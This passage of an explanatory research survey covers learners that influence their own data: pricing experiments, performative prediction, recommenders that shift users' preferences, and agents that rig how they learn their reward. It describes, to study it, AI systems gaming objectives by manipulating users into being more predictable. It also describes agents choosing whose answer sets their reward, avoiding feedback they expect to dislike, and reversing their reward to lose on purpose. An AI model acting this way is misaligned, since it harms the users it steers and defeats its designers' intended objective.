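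They fix this by forbidding the seller from charging prices too close to the average of its past prices. The forbidden interval narrows over time, so the deviations lose less revenue, but the prices stay spread out enough to estimate the slope. The seller eventually learns the best price, and its total loss grows only slightly faster than √*T*. Also in 2014, N. Bora Keskin and Assaf Zeevi proved that no policy can make the loss grow more slowly than order √*T* when the seller knows neither parameter of a linear demand curve. They reached this rate, up to a logarithmic factor, by forcing the price to differ from its past average by at least a multiple of *t* to the power −1/4, the same rate at which the random pushes shrink in LQR.

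Keskin and Zeevi also considered a seller who knows exactly how much it sells at one established price. The seller then has only the slope to learn, and any other price gives information about it. The best possible loss falls to order log *T*, as it does for a regulator that knows *b*.

The shop stuck at 5 can experiment cheaply. If it alternates between 4.50 and 5.50, it loses an average of 0.25 a day. If daily sales vary at random with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of its slope estimate is 0.5 after 64 days, which is small enough for it to begin to doubt that the slope is 2. By then it will have lost 16 in revenue, which it would recover in three days at the right price.

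### The cost of ignoring information, and the status of random noise

A minimum-variance regulator, or an LQR controller that knows how its inputs act, loses almost nothing by choosing inputs without regard to what they will reveal, because good control happens to produce the data it needs. When a change that the data cannot reveal matters for control, the same approach can worsen performance by a fixed amount at every step, indefinitely. The loss may be small, as with the 7% in the LQR example, but avoiding it takes so little probing that it is worthwhile in almost any long run.

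As in the knob problem, the gain from probing comes entirely from knowledge, since the pushes do not alter *a* or *b*.

Whether random noise counts as steering the data is less clear. A controller whose worn valve jitters is still an incentive-free learner, even if the jitter supplies all the excitation it needs. Strictly speaking, a controller with noise that an engineer adds on purpose is not an incentive-free learner, because the noise is there only for the data. But the engineer chooses the noise in advance, and the controller does not weigh any action by what it would learn from it. Each random push is independent of the state and the current estimate, so the controller can't use the pushes to seek out some observations and avoid others. An outsider can also read the noise level from the schedule and limit it.

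Rantzer's exploration term and Kumar and Becker's optimism are closer to full steering, since the controller's past data determine where it experiments. The pricing rules fall in between, because a schedule sets the size of the minimum deviation but its direction depends on past prices and the current estimate.

A learner that explores with scheduled noise still has an incentive to probe more cleverly. The incentive is weak in LQR, because undirected noise already achieves the best possible growth rate of regret, and a cleverer controller could reduce regret only by a constant or logarithmic factor. In the corridor, a learner that chose its experiments could do exponentially better than one that relied on noise, so planning or selection by results would strongly favour learners that steer their training data.

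## Predictors and recommenders that make their own data easier to predict

A prediction can change the thing it predicts. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like cookery clips and so shows her more of them, she may come to like them more, which makes the site's next prediction about her more likely to be right. This differs from a regulator's pushes and a shop's trial prices, which provide information about something that stays the same.

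Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for this effect, a change in a learner's input data caused by its own outputs. The shift can affect which people the data comes from, as when a news site drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, or how a given person behaves, as with the cookery clips. Changes that would happen anyway don't count. For example, a crash-prediction model trained in summer will get data from icy roads in winter whatever it predicts.

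Predictors can change their own data in useful ways. A collision alarm does so by preventing the collisions it predicts, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a timely prediction of illness can help prevent the illness. Problems arise when a designer wants accurate predictions about people as they are, but the learner can score better by changing them.

### Lowering the noise instead of the uncertainty

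Suppose a learner predicts a quantity that varies around its mean with variance *v*, and the learner's belief about that mean has variance *P*. Its best prediction is its estimate of the mean, with expected squared error *v* + *P*.

Probing lowers *P* but not *v*, just as no experiment with the knob could remove the noise of 1 from each attempt. Auto-induced shift can lower *v*, so a learner that already knows the mean and has nothing to gain from probing can still gain by making the quantity vary less.

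A site that shows a visitor only cookery can predict with confidence that her future clicks will be on cookery, because it has given her nothing else to click on. The martingale property stops a probing controller from choosing the direction in which its estimate moves, but it doesn't limit this gain in predictability.

### A test with two targets

Krueger and colleagues built a very small prediction problem to test which learning algorithms exploit this kind of gain. At each step the learner predicts two numbers and pays the squared error on each. Both numbers have mean zero, so the best predictions for the current step are 0 and 0. The second number always has variance 1. The first has variance σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly 0.

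Predicting *c* for the second number gives an expected squared error of 1 + *c*². A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the loss now and removes σ² from the loss at the next step, so it lowers the total loss when σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, the expected loss per step is 2 for a learner that always predicts zero and about 1.25 for one that always predicts slightly more than 0.5. A learner that knew all the rules from the start would gain just as much, because the second strategy doesn't help the learner discover any unknown fact.

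Plain gradient descent does not find this strategy, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current loss, which moves the second prediction towards zero whatever the value of σ². In the experiments, learners trained this way kept the second prediction low and so passed the test.

Krueger and colleagues call the incentive in this case *hidden*. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is hidden if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would still learn that behaviour no more often than chance, and *revealed* otherwise. The cautious driver's incentive to test her brakes is hidden in a similar way.

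Population-based training revealed the incentive. This method trains many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners by their loss on the last step before each replacement. A learner whose second prediction had drifted above 0.5 by chance had an easier first target on that step, so it tended to rank higher and be copied. Large populations often failed the test because they were more likely to contain such a learner, and frequent replacement gave it more chances to spread.

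The loss function was the same in both cases. Adding a selection step to gradient descent was enough to change the behaviour, even though gradient descent still pulled every learner's second prediction towards zero. The hire firm selected for brake tests in the same way when it kept only its cheapest drivers.

### A short-sighted agent that cooperates with itself

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

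| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Each time an agent cooperates, it gets half a point less now and a full point more at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should consider only its immediate reward and defect. A standard policy-gradient algorithm defected, but with population-based training, many agents cooperated.

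One explanation is that selection depends on rewards over more steps than the agent optimizes for. If replacement happens every ten steps, an agent that cooperated on the ninth step gets a higher reward on the tenth. This doesn't explain why the agents also cooperated when replacement happened after every step. In that case selection relies on a correlation, because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too and is collecting the reward for it. In a population of cooperators, an agent that switches to defection earns 0.5 for one step. It then earns −0.5 per step while the others earn 0, and selection removes it.

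To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised the total reward over the last few steps. Cooperation appeared only when the total covered more than one step.

The correlation also affected an agent with no outer algorithm. Q-learning keeps an average of the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If the previous move were equally likely to be either action, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last move sees a biased sample. Whenever the average for defecting rises above the average for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 at each further step, until the average for defecting falls back below the one for cooperating. In 10 of 30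 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and the two averages stayed close to each other, at about −0.07. Some of these runs still showed the pattern after 50,000 steps.

The Q-learning result depends on unusual starting conditions. Krueger and colleagues had to give the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection, and set the first state as if it had just cooperated. Without this, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't show that failures are common. The lack of a guarantee also matters for plans to train language models myopically.

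### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which runs several learners in as many copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner accepts a loss to make the next step easier, the learner that arrives next gets the benefit. Since population-based training compares learners with one another, helping another learner lowers a learner's own rank.

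This worked in both tests. Undesired behaviour fell almost to the level of the plain algorithms, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with replacement after every step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

The remedy failed in a more realistic setting. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article she will click, and the site puts one article at the top of the page. Users of her type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like that article, and slightly more interested in articles of that kind. The network can become more accurate by learning what users like, by losing the users it predicts badly, or by making users' interests more uniform.

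One experiment compared 20 trials that used population-based training to select for accuracy with 20 that did not. Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

The simulation is designed so that some shift happens with any algorithm. A more accurate recommender might also move users faster simply because it shows them what they like, so comparing networks of equal accuracy is more informative. Selection was associated with more shift above 60% accuracy and with less shift at low accuracy. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. The pattern held only if the user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

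Here, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift, and it mainly slowed learning in the trials without selection. Krueger and colleagues had expected it to work poorly in this setting, because the copies of the site diverge and a network then needs to behave differently in each one. This limits its use with real people, whose circumstances differ from the start.

### Retraining and the risk that a model creates

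Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supply a mathematical framework for predictions that influence their own targets. Let θ stand for the parameters of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of the data after someone puts that model into use. The loss on a data point *z* is ℓ(*z*; θ). The *performative risk* is the expected loss of a model on the data that it brings about:

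PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *z* ~ D(θ)

Most organisations retrain when their data change, rather than minimising performative risk. They collect data under the current model, find the model that fits those data best, deploy it and repeat. A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

For example, suppose a forecaster publishes a number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome *y* has mean 0 and variance 1 − 0.4θ, so higher forecasts make the outcome steadier. With squared error, the performative risk is:

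PR(θ) = θ² + 1 − 0.4θ

Retraining sets θ to the mean of the observed outcomes, which is 0 whatever the last forecast was, so the stable point is θ = 0, with a risk of 1. The optimum is θ = 0.2, with a risk of 0.96. The optimal forecast is deliberately above the mean outcome, which adds 0.04 to the loss but removes 0.08 of the variance. This example is a smooth version of the two-target test.

Perdomo and colleagues give another example in which the forecast shifts the average outcome. A feature *X* is either 1 or −1, and a coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*. The forecast for heads is ½ + θ*X*, so ε measures how far the forecast fulfils itself. The stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both equal to 0.2, the results are:

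| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when *X* = 1 | Actual frequency | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effect of the forecast | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is exactly right, but the optimal forecast exaggerates by more than six percentage points because exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

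In this example, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, with the distance to the stable point shrinking fivefold each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges whenever the data respond weakly enough to the model. Let ε now be the most that the distribution can move per unit of change in θ. Let γ measure how sharply the loss curves in θ, and β how strongly the data affect the slope of the loss. Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

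If outcomes respond more strongly to the forecast, retraining may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, repeated retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever and are wrong every time.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the distance between a stable point and an optimum is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. A learner whose predictions have little influence therefore has little to gain from steering. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that stable points and optima can be far apart when these conditions fail.

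### The part of the gradient that rewards steering

The model parameters enter the performative risk twice, once through the predictions and once through the data. It helps to write the risk with a separate symbol for each role. In the forecaster's example, the loss of forecast θ on data produced by forecast φ is:

L(θ, φ) = θ² + 1 − 0.4φ

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the gradient of the risk in the same way. The first term, which rewards fitting the data better, is the slope with respect to θ with the data held fixed. Here it is 2θ. The second term, which rewards changing the data, is the slope with respect to φ with the forecast held fixed. Here it is −0.4.

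Retraining uses only the first term, so it stops where 2θ = 0. At that point the second term still shows that raising the forecast would lower the risk. The two terms cancel at θ = 0.2. More generally, if *p*(*z*; θ) is the probability density of the data under D(θ), the second term is:

average of ℓ(*z*; θ) × ∇ log *p*(*z*; θ)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Gradient descent on this term makes high-loss data rarer and low-loss data more common, even if the predictions become no more accurate for any particular case.

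*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the two routes "learning" and "steering", and *Performative Power* (2022) draws the same distinction. If the current forecast is 0, the risk of switching to θ is the learning part, θ² + 1, plus the steering part, −0.4θ.

A learner can estimate the first term from its present data, but the second depends on how the data would respond to a different model. Izzo and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with several rounds of ordinary gradient steps and records how the data change from one model to the next. In the example, forecasts of 0 and 0.1 would produce variances of 1 and 0.96, which gives the slope of −0.4. The algorithm then uses both terms in its updates. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) also estimates the response during learning, for a learner that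 knows the type of distribution but not how its parameters depend on the model.

Such a learner has a reason to experiment on people to find out how they respond (gain through knowledge) and to use what it learns to steer them into being easier to predict (gain through the world). If it already knew how they respond, experimenting would have no value, but steering would still lower its risk by 0.04.

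Only the steering part requires experiments. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, data collected under one model are enough to calculate how every other model would perform on those data. The remaining uncertainty is about how the data would shift. They describe an exploration method by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses this fact to rule out some models without deploying them. The less the data shift in response to the model, the less exploration the method needs.

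### How far retraining resembles certainty equivalence

Repeated retraining, like certainty-equivalence control, fits a model to the data that its last choice produced and then acts as if that model were true, so it is also incentive-free learning. Both methods can settle at a point where the model fits the data but a better choice exists, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

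The comparison fails because the two learners miss the better choice for different reasons. The regulator estimates the effect of its own inputs, and it does badly because that estimate is wrong. Given the true values of *a* and *b*, it would switch to the best rule at once. The retrained predictor has no estimate of its own influence, so it minimises only part of the risk, as if that influence were zero. Giving it the formula for the variance, 1 − 0.4θ, would change nothing, because retraining has no step that uses it.

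The method in *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) is closer to certainty equivalence. It deploys a range of models, fits a description of how the data respond, and then computes the best model as if that description were exact. After these initial experiments, it never acts in order to learn. It still steers the data, because its calculation includes the effect of its predictions on them. In general, certainty equivalence removes a learner's incentive to act in order to learn, but the learner still has an incentive to change the world to its advantage whenever its model includes its own influence.

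Such a learner also faces the regulator's problem of closed-loop identification. In the coin example, a constant forecast of 75% and an observed frequency of 75% are consistent with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, but also with μ = 0.25 and no influence at all. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove more generally that if every prediction is a fixed function of a person's features, the effects of the prediction and the features cannot in general be separated using data from that predictor. Randomness in the predictions solves the problem, as random pushes do for the regulator. Predictions that take only a few distinct values can also help, as can a deployed model that is much more complex than the relationship it describes. All these solutions require the organisation to record its predictions along with the outcomes.

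Steering can also make learning harder. In the knob problem, a larger turn always gave a sharper measurement, but Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find the opposite trade-off in *Performative Learning Theory*. They study how well a model trained on a sample of people works for everyone else when the people in the sample have reacted to its earlier predictions. Their guarantee weakens as the share of people who react grows. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while everyone else does the opposite.

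Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, about 3% had changed in at least one recorded feature, which the researchers treat as a response to predictions. Under the guarantee, the model's error on the wider population exceeds its error on the sample by at most 0.3 units of logistic loss, with 95% confidence. Of this, 0.29 comes from the reactions and only 0.01 from the limited size of the sample. These are worst-case limits, so the real error could be much smaller. The shifted data still help the learner estimate how many people in the wider population will react.

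### People who respond slowly

Whether a short-sighted learner has an incentive to steer its data depends on how soon people respond to its model. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the data change in response to a new model before the model is scored, so a learner that minimises the performative risk will steer even if it considers only a single step. In the two-target test, the benefit arrives one step later, so a learner that considers only the current step has no reason to steer.

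Most users of a recommender probably respond gradually. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the example of a music service, where listening habits depend on the whole history of past playlists. Suppose the variance in the forecaster's example moves only a tenth of the way towards 1 − 0.4θ at each step. A forecaster that minimises the loss at the current step then chooses θ = 0.02, while one that minimises the long-run average loss still chooses 0.2. The longer horizon therefore makes the incentive ten times as strong, although the forecaster's influence is the same. This long-run objective corresponds to the "long-term performative risk" in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026).

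### Recommenders that shift preferences

Companies increasingly train recommenders by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated what this could do to users' preferences. Each simulated user's preferences determine how engaging she finds an item. As she uses the service, her preferences drift towards ones the service seems likely to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so that a recommender could get more engagement from them.

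Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender's choices in three ways: by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises one step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
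| Optimises the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimises the long run, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement and drove users' preferences into one narrow region. Its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences those users started with. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. A learner can therefore cause a harmful shift without an incentive to do so, and hiding the incentive doesn't preserve users' preferences.

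The long-run recommender gained partly by changing the world, since its users became less random. But its advantage disappears under the original standard, which shows that it also gained by changing the objective. A recommender, like a language model trained on user ratings, gets its score from the people it influences, so when it changes what they like, it also changes what counts as a good recommendation.

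The penalty in the last row favours choices that users would also have liked under their initial preferences and under those they would have developed if shown random items. It lowered engagement by about 30% and greatly raised the other two scores. A company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of the users from records of what they saw and chose. A penalised recommender trained entirely on this model did almost as well with the simulated users as one trained on the users themselves. Its three scores summed to 15.52, compared with 16.05 for the other recommender.

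The user model was also biased. It estimated the sum at 8.91 for the unpenalised long-run recommender in the table, when the true figure was 6.33. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a company relying on it would have underestimated the harm.

These numbers are weak evidence of how large such effects are in practice. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-run recommender would act on the incentive, and real preferences change for many more reasons than simulated ones. Their penalty also counts harmless changes against the recommender, such as when a user discovers a subject she is glad to know about.

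Users may be less passive than those in the simulation. In the mathematical model of *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), people can limit the drift in their opinions by consuming less. The platform earns more from people who don't react, so its interests conflict with theirs.

### Evidence from real platforms

How much a firm can gain by steering people depends on how much it can change their behavior. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *performative power* and define it as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm. A firm with no performative power can only learn from the data people already produce. In a simple model, two competing firms with interchangeable services have no performative power because users can freely switch between them.

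Search engines appear to have considerable power over what people click. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a randomised experiment in which a browser extension rearranged people's search results. Consistently moving the top result down could change its traffic by as much as 66%. They combine this with assumed figures for a shopping site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, and estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the site's incoming traffic. Neither result shows whether any algorithm has learned to use that power.

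*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that resembles Carroll and colleagues' random baseline. For some users of a real platform, the researchers replaced the numerical profile that the recommender used with one drawn at random from other users. These users saw less popular posts than other users did, because the random profiles didn't represent real users' tastes. The effects were larger for people with more extreme preferences. Random recommendations therefore have their own influence on users, so they are only a rough guide to how preferences would develop without a recommender.

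In the clearest recent case of a recommender behaving differently because its data was altered, the gain seems to come from knowledge. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. The platform chose users at random and, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted videos to them in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to sleep. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and their use stayed higher for several weeks afterwards.

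Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. The recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and got little evidence that it was wrong. This is incomplete learning, as with the shop that never tries a different price. The campaign supplied the missing evidence, and the recommender kept showing more celebrity content after the campaign ended. The recommender did not choose this experiment, but the result suggests that a recommender that chose its own experiments could raise engagement without changing anyone's tastes.

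Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign almost certainly caused the rise in use. The explanation for the rise is less certain. Luo and colleagues support theirs with data on what users saw and how they responded, but the videos might also have made some people more interested in celebrities, which would be gain through the world. To test this, the platform could stop the recommender from updating for some of the treated users and check whether they became more likely to watch a celebrity video when they saw one. An increase would mean that the campaign had changed their tastes, while no increase would suggest that it had probably only revealed tastes they already had.

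## An agent that learns its reward by asking people it can choose between

A recommender can raise its score by changing what its users like. An agent that is still learning its objective may be able to do so more directly, by choosing whose answer will determine that objective.

Designers often have an agent learn its *reward function*, the rule that scores outcomes, because a good rule is hard to write by hand. The agent usually finishes learning before it starts to optimise. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that learns and optimises at the same time, so its actions can affect the rule that will score them. Their main example is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. He asks one parent and treats the answer as final. His reward is 10 if the parent says "banker" and 1 if the parent says "doctor",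 because the doctor's reward function is harder to satisfy.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Here, a *learning process* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, based on everything the agent has done and observed. The child's rule gives probability 1 to whichever career the parent names.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about those facts. With *R* for a reward function, *h* for a history and μ for a possible environment, this means:

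P(*R* | *h*) = sum over μ of P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*)

The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function, averaged over everything the agent might observe, is the same whatever the agent does. It is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change that average. The child's rule can be any of these, depending on what he believes about his parents:

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Type of process |
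|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is a fact about the child's world, and he can learn it by asking either parent. If he already knows that they disagree and how, he learns nothing by asking. He picks his reward function by choosing which parent to ask, and he will pick the one that gives him a reward of 10.

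The case with four equally likely pairs is harder to classify. Both parents are equally likely to say "banker", so the child can't push the result towards banking by choosing whom to ask. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", he becomes certain of banking if he asks his mother and certain of medicine if he asks his father, and no fact about that world could make both conclusions right.

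### A martingale that the designer has to build in

Under an unriggable process, the expected reward function is a martingale, like the driver's belief about her brakes. Her belief had this property automatically because it concerned a fixed fact, but "the reward function" may not refer to any fact, so a reward-learning process has the property only if the designer builds it in. Accurate beliefs are not enough, since a child who knows in advance what each parent will answer can still choose his own objective by choosing which parent to ask.

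The probability that the mother would say "banker" minus the probability that the father would equals the probability that only she would say it minus the probability that only he would. The process is therefore unriggable only if these two kinds of disagreement are equally likely. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that this balance is fragile, since the child could upset it by reading a parent's diary.

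Suppose all four pairs of answers are equally likely and the child learns from the diary what his father would say. If the answer is "banker", the child asks his father; if it is "doctor", he asks his mother, who may still say "banker". This raises the child's chance of getting the banker's reward function from 50% to 75%, and his expected reward from 5.5 to 7.75. If the parents had agreed beforehand, the child would have learned the answer early from the diary, but his average chance would have stayed at 50%.

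Procedures that look careful can be riggable too. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. It could first work out which guard is truthful and then believe him. But if it is almost sure who is truthful, expects him to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide, it can stop investigating just short of certainty, or force him to say "death". Asking a random guard at once is unriggable, but that guard may well be the liar, so unriggability doesn't ensure that the agent learns what the designer wanted.

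### Manipulation that leaves the average alone

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess match to show that an agent can also manipulate an unriggable process. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent normally gets a point if its side wins. Before the toss, however, it can reverse the reward so that it gets a point if its opponent wins.

Reversing the reward doesn't change the average, since either way the agent has a 50% chance of a reward for a white win and a 50% chance of a reward for a black win. But an agent that wins half its games can expect half a point if it leaves the reward alone and close to a full point if it reverses the reward, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

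The martingale property limits the average probability of each reward function, but not which reward function goes with which situation. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggests comparing unriggability to a treatment with no average effect, and uninfluenceability to a treatment with no effect on any individual. In the chess match, reversing changes the reward function for each result of the toss, but the two changes cancel on average.

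According to *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an agent whose real learning process is slow or incomplete may also have a reason to pretend to learn by randomising its preferences. Suppose the child must choose a career while his objective gives equal weight to both reward functions, and each career gives reward only under its own function. Banking is worth 5 to him. If he could settle his objective by tossing a coin, he would expect 5.5, because he could then choose the career that matches the result. A truthful answer would add the same 0.5, but he learns nothing from the coin.

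Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart if the set of possible environments is large enough. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has already decided on the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but now they reveal the ghost's decision.

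The uninfluenceable counterpart leads to the same optimal behaviour as the original process, so a chess agent that used it would still reverse its reward and lose on purpose. Uninfluenceability therefore helps the designer only if the facts that determine the reward function are the ones she cares about.

### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable learning process can lead the agent to choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 he would get by asking his father. But asking the father would give him 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward function, so it is better under both.

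Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. They prove that an agent optimising an unriggable process never does it, but that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the optimal agent does. Relabelling changes which reward function each result stands for but leaves the process itself unchanged.

The proof constructs such a relabelling. If a process is riggable, there are two actions, *a* and *a′*, that lead to different expected reward functions, *R*₁ and *R*₂. The relabelled functions pay:

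| | After action *a* | After action *a′* |
|---|---|---|
| *R*₁ | 1 | 2 |
| *R*₂ | −1 | 0 |

Both reward functions give one more point after *a′* than after *a*. But the agent chooses *a*, because *a* leads it to *R*₁ and a reward of 1, while *a′* leads it to *R*₂ and a reward of 0.

A riggable agent won't necessarily behave this badly, since its reward functions may happen to be harmless. But the theorem means that a designer can't show that a riggable process is safe without checking the reward functions it chooses between.

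### Three failures in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a grid version of the example. The father is one square west of the start, the mother is two squares east, the money is one square north, and a stethoscope is one square south. Getting the money adds 10 under the banker's reward function, getting the stethoscope adds 1 under the doctor's, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. Until the agent asks a parent, its objective is an even mixture of the two functions.

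Armstrong and colleagues compared this standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, which treats the mother's answer as correct whether or not it asks her. They took the mother's answer as the true standard for both agents. Both agents used Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each setting.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own learned objective | Standard agent, by the true standard | Counterfactual agent |
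|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother always says "banker", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent can predict her answer just as well, but its objective doesn't become banking until it hears her say it. It spends five turns visiting her and returning to the money, and earns 0.4 less reward than it would by going there directly. This is another certain loss of reward, since the direct route is better under both reward functions.

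If both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. Its objective stays evenly mixed, so it values the money at half of 10, or 4.9 after the 0.1 penalty for one turn. By the mother's standard, its total reward is −0.1.

With four equally likely pairs, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. Going to him and then to the right square takes three turns, compared with five if it goes to the mother. The parents disagree half the time, and then the agent collects the wrong object and scores −0.3. It scores 5.2 when they agree, so its average is 2.45.

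### Why hearing the answer makes the agent worse off

Suppose someone told the standard agent the answer "doctor" at the start, without a penalty. The agent would fetch the stethoscope for a reward of 0.9 and give up the 4.9 it expected from the money, so the answer would have a value of −4. An observation without a penalty can't hurt an optimiser that keeps the same objective, but this answer replaces the agent's objective. It also gives the agent no new information, because the agent already knew what the parents would say.

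Let *p* be the probability that a parent says "banker", and ignore the cost of walking. Asking is worth 10*p* + (1 − *p*). Not asking leaves the objective evenly mixed, which is worth 5. The agent therefore avoids asking whenever *p* is below about 0.44.

Now suppose that an agent that hasn't asked gives banking a weight of *p* instead of one half. Not asking is then worth 10*p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger, so asking gains the smaller of the two, which is never negative. The refusal came from the rule for an agent that doesn't ask. That rule let the agent keep an even mixture when it already knew which answer it would get.

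All three failures are forms of gain through the objective. None would raise the agent's score if the mother's standard continued to apply. They don't require sophisticated planning, since Q-learning found them using a table of only 36 combinations of location and belief.

### The three controllers in the child's place

The following comparison of certainty-equivalence, cautious and probing controllers is an analysis based on Armstrong and colleagues' grid, not an experimental result, because they didn't test these controllers.

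A cautious agent maximises the average of the two reward functions, using its current weights and ignoring what it might hear later. It walks straight to the money in every setting. By the mother's standard, it scores 9.9 when she says "banker" and −0.1 when she says "doctor", or 4.9 on average when the two are equally likely. With four equally likely pairs of answers, it does twice as well as the standard agent, which followed the father's advice. When both parents would say "doctor", it gets the same low score as the agent that refuses to ask.

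A certainty-equivalence agent acts as if the more probable reward function were the true one. When the two are equally probable, the slightest shift in probability decides whether it fetches the money or the stethoscope. Like the cautious agent, it never takes a detour to ask a parent or to avoid one. If a parent happened to stand on its path, it would hear the parent's answer and act on it.

A probing agent's behavior depends on what it considers itself uncertain about. If it takes the learning process as given and plans for its effects, it behaves like the standard agent. The same term in the Bellman equation that led the driver to test her brakes leads this agent to choose which parent to ask. If it instead regards the reward function as a fixed fact that the mother knows, it behaves like the counterfactual agent. It makes the longer trip to her if it is unsure what she will say, and otherwise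 goes straight to the right square.

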